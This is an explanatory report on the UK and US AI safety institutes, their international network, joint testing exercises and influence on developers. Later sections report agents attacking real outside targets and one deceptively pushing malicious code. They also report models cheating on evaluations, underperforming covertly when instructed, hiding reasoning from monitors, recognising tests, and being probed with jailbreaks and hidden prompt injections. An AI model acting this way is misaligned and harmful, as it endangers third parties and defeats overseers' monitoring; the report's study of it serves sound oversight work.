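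Hostility to a body that Biden created fits the events of 2025 better than those of 2026. Lutnick described the first institute as an obstacle to innovation, but he kept it and gave it new tasks. NIST records that Trump's AI Action Plan later directed it to collaborate with leading American developers. Burns was reportedly removed because of his own link to Anthropic, not the centre's link to Biden, so his removal is weaker evidence of hostility than it first appears. Fall lasted only three months even though he had worked for Trump before.

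Rivalry with security officials best explains why the centre was sidelined in 2026. The order gave the NSA and its partners work similar to what the centre was already doing, and the publication halt followed within about a week. The Journal's sources said some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order had created a new group to duplicate the centre's work. That same week, the White House published a national-security memorandum whose section on AI threats mentioned security officials but not the centre.

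This account relies on unnamed people for its claims about motives, and some of them may have taken a side. A more charitable reading is that a model that can break into computer networks should be handled by the agencies that defend those networks, and that publishing some test results would help attackers. This justifies classifying those results, but it is a weaker reason for excluding experienced testers from the decisions, since officials with the right clearances could share classified results with them.

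The centre lacked political backing, but industry was not its main opponent, and at least some of the most important developers cooperated with it. OpenAI asked the administration to give the centre more resources and responsibilities, and its global affairs chief praised the sophistication of the centre's tests. Sacks worried that an overzealous process could slow the release of models, whichever agency ran it.

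When few officials worried about advanced models, the centre, a small civilian office, could test them and publish its findings. It lost ground after Mythos showed that a model could carry out serious cyberattacks, because testing became important enough for cabinet members and security agencies to want control of it. In Britain, presenting AI as a security problem helped the institute because ministers treated it as the security body, but the United States already had much larger security agencies that could claim the work.

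### Would being closer to the White House help?

Some people told the Associated Press that reporting to the White House could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is reasonable because the centre's main weakness in June was its distance from the people who made the decisions. Jade Leung's post in the British prime minister's AI Taskforce also supports the argument to some extent.

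But the British government announced Leung's appointment, and her institute has its own director and continues to publish. The American arrangement is informal, and the centre's acting director also runs NIST. Critics fear that White House officials could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, said the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

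The arrangement could give the centre more influence but less independence. A president's adviser can be very influential without publishing anything, but then the public and Congress have to take the administration's word for what the tests found. A permanent director and a larger regular budget would be signs of higher standing. To show that it was still independent, the centre would have to publish an unwelcome finding about an important American model.

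## What has become of the other institutes and their network?

The British and American bodies have eight partner institutes and offices in the Network, which launched in November 2024. In 2026 at least four of the eight still had "safety" in their names: the institutes of Singapore, Canada and Australia, and the Safety Unit of the EU AI Office. The Network dropped the word from its own name in December 2025. Its main product since then, a guide to testing AI models, leaves out most of the methods that institutes use to look for catastrophic risks.

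### The eight partners, India and China

*The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 survey by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, recorded who hosted the early bodies and how much money they had. The dates and sums in the table come from that survey, so they describe how the bodies started and are a poor guide to their present size. A dash marks a point the survey did not cover. The last column shows what each body has since contributed to the Network's joint work.

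| Body | Home in government | First leader | Early money | Contribution to the Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | European Commission, digital department | May 2024 | €46.5 million, from existing budgets | Ran cybersecurity tests |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | February 2024 | Unclear | Ran its own tests in Japanese |
| Singapore | Infocomm Media Development Authority | June 2022 | S$50 million grant, 2022 | Led two rounds of testing |
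| France | A computer science institute (Inria) and a measurement laboratory (LNE) | July 2024 | Unclear | Supplied test tasks; wrote on priorities for evaluators |
| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | – | C$50 million over five years | Wrote on what evaluators should publish |
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | – | – | Ran tests in Mandarin and on cybersecurity |
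| South Korea | – | – | – | Ran its own variations of a test |
| Kenya | – | – | – | Wrote ten new fraud tasks |
| India | – | – | – | Not a member |

Canada's funding averages C$10 million a year, far below the British budget. Singapore's grant went to the Digital Trust Centre two years before the centre became an institute, and the survey could not establish how much was left. Institutes that started late or grew out of older bodies could still work quickly. By 2024, Singapore had already tried to break the safeguards of a frontier model, while most other bodies were still hiring.

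France's member has changed the most. In 2024 the survey listed an AI Evaluation Centre run by Inria and LNE, but by 2026 the member was the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'IA, or INESIA. The UK institute translates *sécurité* as "security", but the French word can also mean "safety", so France has avoided the choice between the two that Britain and the United States made.

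The Indian Express counts India and China among the countries that have formed institutes similar to Britain's, but neither belongs to the Network. The Network grew out of the 2024 Seoul Statement of Intent, which China did not sign. Germany and Italy signed but have no seats of their own, though the AI Office represents them as EU members. Kenya joined the Network without signing the statement.

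The Network has tested models in the languages of both absent countries, China and India. Australia ran one set of Mandarin tests. Other members translated prompts into Telugu in one exercise and added Hindi in the next, but no Indian institute took part. When the testers used AI models to grade other models' behaviour, the AI graders disagreed with humans most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

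Testing models in Indian languages was an obvious subject for an Indian institute whose government was hosting a summit on AI's economic impact. Safeguards that work best in English do little for a farmer or clerk who uses a model in Telugu, so this testing serves both safety and adoption. The companies' New Delhi commitments addressed the subject, but the summit declaration named no institute, including India's. Hosting may help a government's testers promote a subject that suits the growth agenda, but it gave India's institute no formal role in the outcome.

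### What legal powers add: the EU AI Office

The EU AI Office is the only member of the network that can demand information from developers and fine them, because it enforces the EU's AI Act. In theory, these powers remove the main weakness of an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation, because a developer can't lawfully ignore a regulator's valid demand.

In 2026, however, Anthropic gave the British testers early access to Mythos but did not give it to the AI Office, even though the Office has more legal power. Some developers had already told the Centre for Future Generations, anecdotally, that they worked with the British because the British did the best work. The Centre also suggested that the Office's double role as tester and enforcer could make it harder to win companies' trust. A company that shows testers an unfinished model is inviting them to find faults, and it has more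 to lose if they can also punish it. The Office's powers are therefore probably more useful for getting records and corrections from an unwilling company than for getting early access to a model.

The think tank went further and argued that the Office was not really a safety institute. The European Commission had designed it to enforce a law and later gave it the duties of a safety institute. More than 104 days after its launch, it still had no chief scientist or head of its safety unit. The UK institute published its first progress report after 81 days, and the US centre hired Paul Christiano to lead its safety work after 74. The Centre for Future Generations suggested leaving risk assessment to a new scientific body, perhaps a "CERN for AI", and limiting the Office to enforcement.

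The hiring comparison was fair for 2024 but covers only a few months. A year later, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the Office ran the Network's cybersecurity tests with Britain and Australia. By then it could do at least some of the technical work itself. Separating the testers from the enforcers would also have a drawback, since the enforcers would have to rely on someone else's assessment of what a model can do.

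A second advantage of legal backing is that it can make good practice an obligation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to show that they measure what they claim to, that their results hold outside the test, and that others can reproduce them. The Network gives evaluators much the same advice, but following it is voluntary.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October 2026 that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which relayed a Reuters story. Around 400 scientists disagreed that present arrangements were adequate and asked for a new international body to set containment standards. The text of the Act may well cover the risk, but whether that is enough depends on the EU's AI Office noticing that a system is dangerous, which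 takes the kind of staff it was slow to hire.

### What the Network promised

The ten members launched the Network in San Francisco. In its mission statement of 21 November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety and help governments understand the risks of advanced systems. It set out four areas of work:

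- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, with members sharing the most relevant results;
- common best practice for testing, including joint tests;
- shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret a test;
- help for countries at every level of development to take part.

Each of the four contains the phrase "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so no member has to share a particular result or join a particular test. This made it easy for ten governments with different laws and secrets to sign, but it left the Network with no way to enforce what they signed.

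The statement calls the Network a "forum" and sets no voting rule, secretariat or budget. In practice, the members publish the points they all accept and list the rest as open questions. In February 2026, for example, they listed eight areas of consensus on testing and five open questions, including how flexible a template for evaluation reports should be. If the members always reach agreement this way, each has close to a veto over what the Network publishes in its own name.

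### Three joint tests

| | First, autumn 2024 | Second, published June 2025 | Third, published July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | US, UK, Singapore | Nine members, without the US | Nine members, without the US |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Two agents for fraud and data leaks; two open models for cybersecurity |
| Subject | School maths, reading comprehension, multilingual knowledge | Safeguards in ten languages | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; cybersecurity |
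| Main lesson | Small differences in method change the score | Safeguards are usually somewhat weaker outside English | Agents behaved less safely than chatbots, and AI graders missed more |

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the network's first test. The institutes wanted to learn whether three governments running the same test would get the same results. They chose Meta's Llama because anyone can download it, and they used public question sets that were probably already too easy for it.

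When the Singaporean and American institutes tested the same model on school maths problems, Singapore at first measured 89.9% and the Americans 96.4%, although both had given the model the same eight worked examples. The teams compared their code and found that it differed in how it extracted the model's final answers and in how long it allowed answers to be. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The British institute got 94.8%.

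The gap on the reading test was harder to remove because it came from a choice rather than a bug. The Americans told the model to reason step by step and spent time improving their instructions, while the British and Singaporeans gave it basic ones. The model scored 82.7 in the American test, 77.5 in the Singaporean and 73.3 in the British, on a scale of 0 to 100 that combines the share of its answers that were right with the share of the right answers it found. If governments had agreed on a limit of 80 for some dangerous ability and measured it in these three ways, the same model would have exceeded the limit only in the American test. The severe-risk thresholds that ministers promised at Seoul would have needed a common method as well as a common number.

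Singapore led the second test. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports it in full. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts and gave each model about 700 per language. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Another model graded the answers, and then people who knew the language checked them.

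Results in other languages stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of the English ones. Jailbreak protection was the weakest safeguard and protection of intellectual property the strongest. Mandarin and Japanese lagged, as did languages with less training data. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. An automatic grader can easily misclassify such an answer as a refusal, and Vij and colleagues concluded that people still had to check the subtle cases.

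These findings are modest, and the participants presented them that way. They did a single run per language, with few people to check each one. They named the two models but did not say which model produced which result. This suited an exercise about method, but it meant that neither Mistral nor Google had a published score to account for.

### The test of agents

In the third exercise, the Network moved from testing chatbots to testing agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, including English. Each agent received 156 tasks per language, of three types. Some asked for something plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's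 money to a stranger. The rest were harmless but easy to mishandle, such as posting a list of messages when one of them contained a password. All the tools were simulated, so the agents' actions had no real-world effects.

The larger agent, a closed model, passed 46% of its tasks on average, and the smaller open one passed 23%. Even the best results for a single type of risk were only about 60 to 70%, compared with about 99% in the chatbot exercise. Overall pass rates were slightly higher in English, but only one of the two agents did better in English.

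The strict definition of a pass makes the agents look more dangerous than they were. An agent failed if it refused an innocent task, and could also fail because it didn't manage to use its tools, which happened in around 30% of the innocent tasks in English. A 23% pass rate therefore does not necessarily mean that the agent did something harmful in the other 77% of cases. It is more worrying that technical failures can also hide risks. An agent that fails to complete a fraud because it can't use its tools well may complete one once it becomes more capable, and Seah and colleagues warn that such failures made it hard to judge how safe better agents would be.

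The two models that graded the agents' behaviour also did badly. One disagreed with human annotators in 15 to 36% of cases and the other in 23 to 41%, depending on the language. They were usually too lenient. They classed one task as innocent even though it required an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one. The agents also sometimes recognised that they were being tested. One used an invented identity to apply for an American social security number, while noting that such simulations should be used responsibly.

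Separately, Britain, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two openly available models on two sets of cybersecurity challenges to find out which details of a test's set-up change an agent's score. Of the Network's joint tests, this came closest to the severe risks in the Bletchley Declaration. None of the three exercises covered biological or chemical weapons, or a system escaping human control.

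The Network's membership helps explain this. Testing models for weapons risks requires classified knowledge, which governments do not share with nine others, and a developer would hesitate to send an unreleased model to ten institutes. Britain and the United States kept this work between themselves, as in their joint test of Claude. The Network's tests mainly helped less experienced members, who could learn the methods on public models.

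### The new name

The Network met in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, and took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government's press release on the change, said the new name reflected the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The release uses the word "safety" only when giving the old name. It presents public trust as vital to AI adoption, which it says would bring new jobs and opportunities for businesses.

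The trade press noticed what was missing. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) put it in the headline.

The American account differs in tone. NIST says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the US centre founded the Network and hosted the San Diego meeting. It says the centre takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter "authoritarian influence", and promises that the centre will keep advocating for US interests. Given these aims, the Network is unlikely to invite China.

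As coordinator, Britain is responsible for writing up the members' discussions. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* set out the points members had agreed on by February 2026. Testers should decide beforehand what a test is for, publish enough detail for others to repeat it, state how uncertain the results are, and explain the main findings so that non-specialists can follow them. They should also consider different languages and cultures, which was the main lesson of the second joint test.

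One question the members could not agree on was whether evaluations should use "risk models", which explain how the ability being tested could lead to real harm. Some attendees pointed out that many tests, such as public benchmarks, do not measure risk. But fifteen months earlier, in 2024, the members had described themselves as organisations that help governments understand risks.

### The best-practice document

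The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, on the margins of another research conference, and completed their first detailed guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) is written for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test models for businesses and governments. It covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another AI model, marks the answers. Its main recommendations follow the order of the work:

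- Define precisely what the test should measure, and check that the chosen questions measure it. Avoid a benchmark on which all the leading models already score near the top, or whose answers a model may have seen in training.
- Divide the questions into separate sets. Use two to five for first experiments, 70 to 80% for improving the instructions and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30% only for the final score.
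- Run each question several times, record every setting, and keep the full logs.
- Compare the automatic grader's marks with human judgements on a representative sample.
- Read the transcripts for cheating, such as looking up the answers online or deleting a software test that the model had failed, and for signs that the model knew it was being tested.

The second recommendation is to hold back some questions for the final test. This prevents a common error, in which a tester keeps adjusting the instructions until the score goes up and then reports that score on the same questions. When there are few questions to begin with, however, holding some back leaves a small final set. In the agent exercise, 20 to 30% of the 156 tasks would be only 31 to 47, so a single task could change the result by two or three percentage points. According to the document, the percentages are a rule of thumb and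 the absolute number of questions matters more.

Much of this advice comes from the members' own mistakes. The first joint test showed why testers have to record their settings, and the next two showed how often automatic graders are wrong. A small company that starts testing models for a hospital or a bank could save months by following the advice, but it would not learn how to check for the dangers that led governments to set up the institutes.

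The document excludes red-teaming (attempts to break a model's safeguards), tests of agents, assessments of specialist skills, studies of whether a model helps people do harmful things, and tests of how a model is inclined to behave. The joint test of Claude in October 2024 relied heavily on the first two. The document also excludes the interpretation of results, so it can help evaluators produce a reliable score but not judge whether that score is worrying. The 2024 mission statement had named interpretation as an example of the guidance the Network would provide.

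The members can reasonably reply that a new evaluator will probably start with automated tests. They have said they will next agree on further practices, particularly for agents. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that some members have also written about harder questions under their own names. Publishing separately lets each institute say something useful without first getting nine others to agree. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a complete product instead of the model alone. The French advised evaluators with little money to ask first what decision their work would inform and what result would change it. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold material such as datasets on weapons and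 cyberattacks.

Australia offers the clearest official take-up of the guidance so far, but it is slight. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) summarised the guidance on 24 July and linked to it. The department says the guidance aims to help evaluators and does not require anyone to use it. The EU code makes similar demands, but it did not adopt them from the Network, whose document came later and cites the code. The guidance most closely resembles NIST AI 800-2, a draft by the US agency on automated benchmark tests. The members built on that draft and refer readers to it throughout. If NIST's final version becomes the standard that companies follow, the Network will have done more to spread an American method than to create an international one.

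### Retreat from safety, or a way to keep the Americans in?

The renaming could mean that the members gave up on safety. The change in their language supports this interpretation, since in 2024 they wanted to "minimize harm" and by 2026 the stated purpose of good testing was "trusted adoption". The narrow scope of the guidance also supports it, because a government that wants to promote AI has no reason to object to advice on keeping logs.

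But this interpretation overstates what the Network did under its original name. It tested a model on school maths, and its later exercises on safeguards and fraud used public models and left the results partly anonymous. Individual institutes, or Britain and the United States together, did the work on the gravest risks, and the renaming did not stop it. Britain, the Network's new coordinator, and the United States, which hosted the San Diego meeting, had already removed the word "safety" from the names of their own institutes. Most of the other members showed no sign of wanting to drop it, and Singapore, Canada and Australia kept it for theirs.

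The other interpretation, that a neutral, technical name allowed the Americans to stay, fits their behaviour better. The United States co-led the first joint test under President Biden but was missing from the next two, both published after President Trump took office. Howard Lutnick had by then removed "safety" from the US centre's name. The centre later hosted the meeting at which the Network dropped the word too, supplied the draft behind the Network's first guidance, and claimed to have founded the Network. No official statement says that Washington asked for the change, so this remains an inference from the timing.

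Calling the result "neutral" is also generous. The British present measurement as a route to trust and jobs, while the Americans present it as a way to spread their values and compete with authoritarian states. The members can agree on how to run a test partly because they have stopped trying to agree on its purpose.

Keeping the United States in the Network still matters a good deal, because most of the leading developers are American and a common method that their government rejected would have little effect on them. But US membership has not given the other members access to models. Britain was coordinating the Network in September 2026, when Trump asked developers to keep new models from its testers.

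## Do the institutes' tests change what AI companies do?

The institutes' tests have helped developers fix weaknesses in their safeguards, but there is little evidence that a test result has changed when a company released a model or who could use it. For example, the UK institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked outside targets without permission in simulations. OpenAI published that finding on the day it released the model in September 2026.

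### What developers have agreed to

The US centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its voluntary agreements in May 2026 and has renegotiated its older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The UK institute, AISI, works with all of these companies except xAI. It announced a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026, in addition to its older work with Anthropic and OpenAI.

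| Term | US centre | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft |
| Version of the model | Often with safeguards reduced or removed | For cyber tests, with the developer's misuse filters switched off |
| Time before release | Not in the May announcement | Varies, and was too short to finish some tests of Astra |
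| Publication | Not in the May announcement | The institute publishes some results, and developers publish others in system cards |

The terms missing from the American column matter most for influence. A tester who gets a model three days before release can warn the developer but can hardly expect it to retrain the model. President Trump's June order specifies up to 30 days, but it covers cyber tests that other agencies lead.

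When CAISI announced the May agreements, it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that developers had not yet released. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings. The stated aims include "driving voluntary product improvements". However, CAISI has published few of these evaluations, so the count is evidence that developers cooperate but not that they improve their products afterwards.

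### Where the tests have worked

The best evidence of influence concerns safeguards. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, a post from September 2025, says that both institutes worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to find and fix vulnerabilities. In 2025 the two companies gave the institutes access to models, documentation, unreleased tools and details of how their safeguards worked, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. A tester who knows how a filter works can go straight to its likely weak points.

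No dated public record shows whether the companies' own staff knew about the faults before the institutes' tests, and both the companies and the institutes benefit from crediting the tests. But the companies probably learn something from the results, since they keep handing over the details of their defences.

The UK institute has continued this work. In February 2026 it introduced an automated attack that can generate jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and in July it described early lessons from trying to evade the software that companies use to monitor their own models.

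Developers have good reasons to accept such help. A jailbreak does a company much less harm if a government tester finds it privately than if a criminal finds it after release, and engineers can often block it with a new filter without delaying the launch. A finding about how the model itself behaves is harder to act on, because fixing it may require more training or a later release.

### Similar scores, different releases

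In spring 2026, the UK institute tested two very capable models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It used 95 short cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty and longer simulations of an attack on a whole network. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the average pass rates on the expert-level tasks.

| Model | Developer | Expert-level tasks passed |
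|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 71.4% |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 52.4% |
| Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 48.6% |

GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps of a simulated intrusion into a company network in two of ten attempts. It was the second model to complete the simulation. The institute had earlier reported that Mythos Preview was significantly better at such simulations than previous models.

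The two models had nearly the same score on the institute's cyber tests, but Anthropic then restricted access to Mythos Preview while OpenAI launched GPT-5.5. The companies' different safeguards may explain this, as may the fact that short tasks do not measure everything an attacker needs. Still, the comparison suggests that the institute's cyber scores were at most one consideration among several, and that each company set its own threshold.

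### The August report

The UK institute's most widely noticed finding of the year came from a test that went wrong. On 28 July its security staff saw unusual data leaving a research system. AI agents assigned a cybersecurity exercise had begun acting against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute stopped the runs within about an hour and disclosed the incident on 4 August in its *Incident Report* (AISI, 2026).

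Its staff had been comparing two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. They had left the internet open and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full capabilities. In 10 of the runs, they found 19 actions that went beyond the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

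In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The institute was partly at fault. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise legitimately. The institute had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone and was not watching the runs live. It acknowledged that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. These errors do not fully explain the agents' behavior, since some had all they needed to solve the exercise properly and still went outside it. The institute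 also could not tell to what extent the agents believed the situation was fictional.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second tester disclosed similar behaviour on the same day. Two weeks earlier, the UK institute had found that every model it tested tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations at least sometimes. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

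The report is encouraging in one respect. The institute depends on Anthropic and OpenAI for access, yet within a week of the discovery it published an unflattering account of both companies' models and of its own mistakes. It has since changed its security and, in October, published an analysis of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. It is less clear what the developers changed. The institute said it was investigating with both companies, and the remedies it listed are all for testers to carry out.

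### GPT-6 Astra

The incident did quickly affect what the institute tested. By the time OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, a month after the report, the UK institute had built a new test for this kind of behaviour and run it on the model. The results appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

This time, other AI models simulated the internet and every system on it, so Astra could not reach anything real. The testers gave Astra a difficult cyber exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked external open-source projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. Astra often asked the user for permission first (81%), but sometimes (27%) it went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

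The drop from 60 to 2 is useful to anyone who runs such agents, because writing a clearer instruction takes little effort. Relying on such instructions as a safeguard is less reassuring, since people often forget to forbid things that seem obviously wrong.

The institute also examined whether people could supervise Astra by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

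| Test by the UK institute | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys instructions about what its written reasoning may contain | 93% | 48% |
| Hardest competition maths it can do without written reasoning, by the time the problems take a person | 30.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes |

Both results suggest that Astra would be harder to supervise. A model that can control its written reasoning could hide its intentions there, and one that can solve hard problems without writing anything down leaves less to inspect. The institute concluded that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but had not tested whether it does so. It found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

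OpenAI's own tests of supervision had similar results, so the institute mostly confirmed what the company knew. The institute's attack test added more. OpenAI had given Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol very hard cyber problems with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of cases and Astra never did. OpenAI took this as one of several signs that Astra is "better aligned" than Sol, meaning that it sticks more reliably to what people intend. On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in its simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's summary of that test in the card does not include this comparison.

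Both results can be true because they come from different situations, and OpenAI warned that a score of zero in its test did not show that Astra would respect every boundary. But someone who read only the company's test results would have had a more favourable view of the model. Correcting that impression is a real contribution, and the institute had to publish its own findings to make it.

The institute's findings did not stop Astra's release, and OpenAI describes no change to the model in response to them. OpenAI extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to outside customers, but it says this system grew out of the one it uses internally. It had tightened its internal controls after agents it was testing in July attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also limited Astra's most dangerous cyber abilities to vetted users. *Path to Astra* attributes the "critical"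 cyber rating behind those limits to OpenAI's own investigation, in which Astra broke out of a web browser's protections and took control of the computer underneath.

### Who gets the credit

Transformer found that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable credit the UK institute with findings but not the US centre. The Astra card fits this pattern. OpenAI gives the British results two sections of their own and does not name the US centre in the main text.

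The pattern is good evidence that the UK institute is more visible, but weaker evidence that the US centre has no effect. Both institutes helped Anthropic and OpenAI fix faults in 2025, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, so the US centre could still do this work. A developer can also publish a finding in a card without fixing the fault, so appearing in a card does not prove influence. Transformer does not report which of the UK institute's findings the companies fixed before release.

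The Astra card also shows how much of the outside testing is now private.

| Subject | Outside testers named in the Astra card |
|---|---|
| Acting within limits, deception | UK institute; Apollo Research |
| Whether people can monitor the model | UK institute |
| Biology | SecureBio, a nonprofit |
| Cyber capabilities | Irregular, a security company |
| Jailbreaks and hidden instructions | Four unnamed private organisations; Gray Swan |

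Private testers did the published work on biology and cyber capabilities, which ministers had argued in 2023 only governments could test. Government testers may have done more in secret, but the UK institute's published contribution to this release was in a field where it needs no classified knowledge.

Politicians, not testers, caused the clearest restrictions and delays of 2026, which affected Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6. Neither Transformer's account of those models nor OpenAI's account of Astra describes a developer holding back a release on an institute's advice.

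### What a short test can miss

The simplest limit on these tests is time. The UK institute could not finish testing how Astra might evade monitoring while working as an agent, and it warned that limited time had made its analysis less thorough. Apollo Research had three days for its tests. More time would also allow longer runs, and the UK institute has shown that agents score higher when testers let them use more computing power. A short test therefore tends to underestimate what a patient attacker could get from the same model.

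A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. In the UK institute's simulated attacks, Astra often considered that the environment might be fake. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the environment is fake, the 12% overstates the real danger. The institute was still running experiments on this when OpenAI published the card.

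Hiding the test from the model is hard. In April the UK institute put an openly available agent in a sealed environment on its own research platform, and the agent still identified the institute by name and worked out who one of the operators was.

Deliberate underperformance would be more serious, because an institute testing for dangerous capabilities assumes the model is trying to do well. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions the model had failed on purpose. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did this covertly. There is no sign that Astra underperforms on purpose without instructions, but an institute with a few days and less access than OpenAI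 is unlikely to be better at detecting it.

Testers also depend on what the developer lets them see. During the British tests of Astra, up to 80% of the summaries of its reasoning were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. After what it learned in July, the institute had planned to use such summaries to watch agents during future cyber tests.

Finally, companies write most of the public record, and they decide how much space each outside finding gets in a system card and what appears next to it. Outsiders can check the card more easily than the model. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares the card with others to judge how transparent and verifiable it is, but does not test the models. An institute that publishes its own results, as the British one did with Astra, is one of the few checks on companies' control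 of the record.

### When access comes late or not at all

All of this depends on the safety institute getting access to the models. According to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*, Politico reported in 2024 that three of the four major developers had not provided access, and the Ada Lovelace Institute blamed the voluntary framework. Access had improved by 2026, when the safety institute was testing the leading models of both Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

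The British testers' access then got worse in September, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from them after a request from the White House. In 2024 the obstacle had been the companies' reluctance, which an institute can reduce by being useful and discreet, but good relations with a developer don't help when the developer's own government objects.

Anyone can test freely downloadable models, so access is not a problem. The UK institute has tested several Chinese ones, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. But these tests usually happen after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the model or add protections to the copies people already have. The results can inform governments and companies that need to defend themselves, but they can affect only the developer's next model.

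Tests before release also do not cover the weeks or months when developers use their models internally before selling them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing. The UK institute, AISI, recognised part of this problem in October 2024, when it suggested that it would be better to test models at intervals throughout their lives, for instance when a model still in training overtakes the best existing one. Developers would then have to give outsiders access long before they have a product ready.

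### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. These evaluators could watch a model during training, see how staff use it, and spend months on questions that the UK institute had to leave unresolved with Astra.

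This could ease the institutes' workload. The British one is too small to follow every model at every company, and it already plans to have METR, a private evaluator, review its own July incident. If embedded evaluators could pass on what they learn, institute staff would know where to look when they ran their own tests.

But Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a fair objection in its title. An evaluator can spend a year inside a company and still produce nothing that outsiders can use, if the company chooses the questions or can veto the report. The value of the promise depends on who selects and pays the evaluators, whether the company can dismiss them, and whether they may tell a government what they find. An institute answers to ministers, and a developer cannot cancel the institute's contract, although the developer can decline the next test.

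The institutes would also compete with private evaluators for the limited time and staff that developers have for outside testers before a launch, and both recruit from the same small group of specialists. They overlap most in studying whether a model keeps to its limits and whether people can monitor it, the work for which the UK institute got credit in the Astra card. This work requires extended access to the model's reasoning and to the company's own monitoring systems. An embedded evaluator would have that access, but a visiting government team often lacks it.

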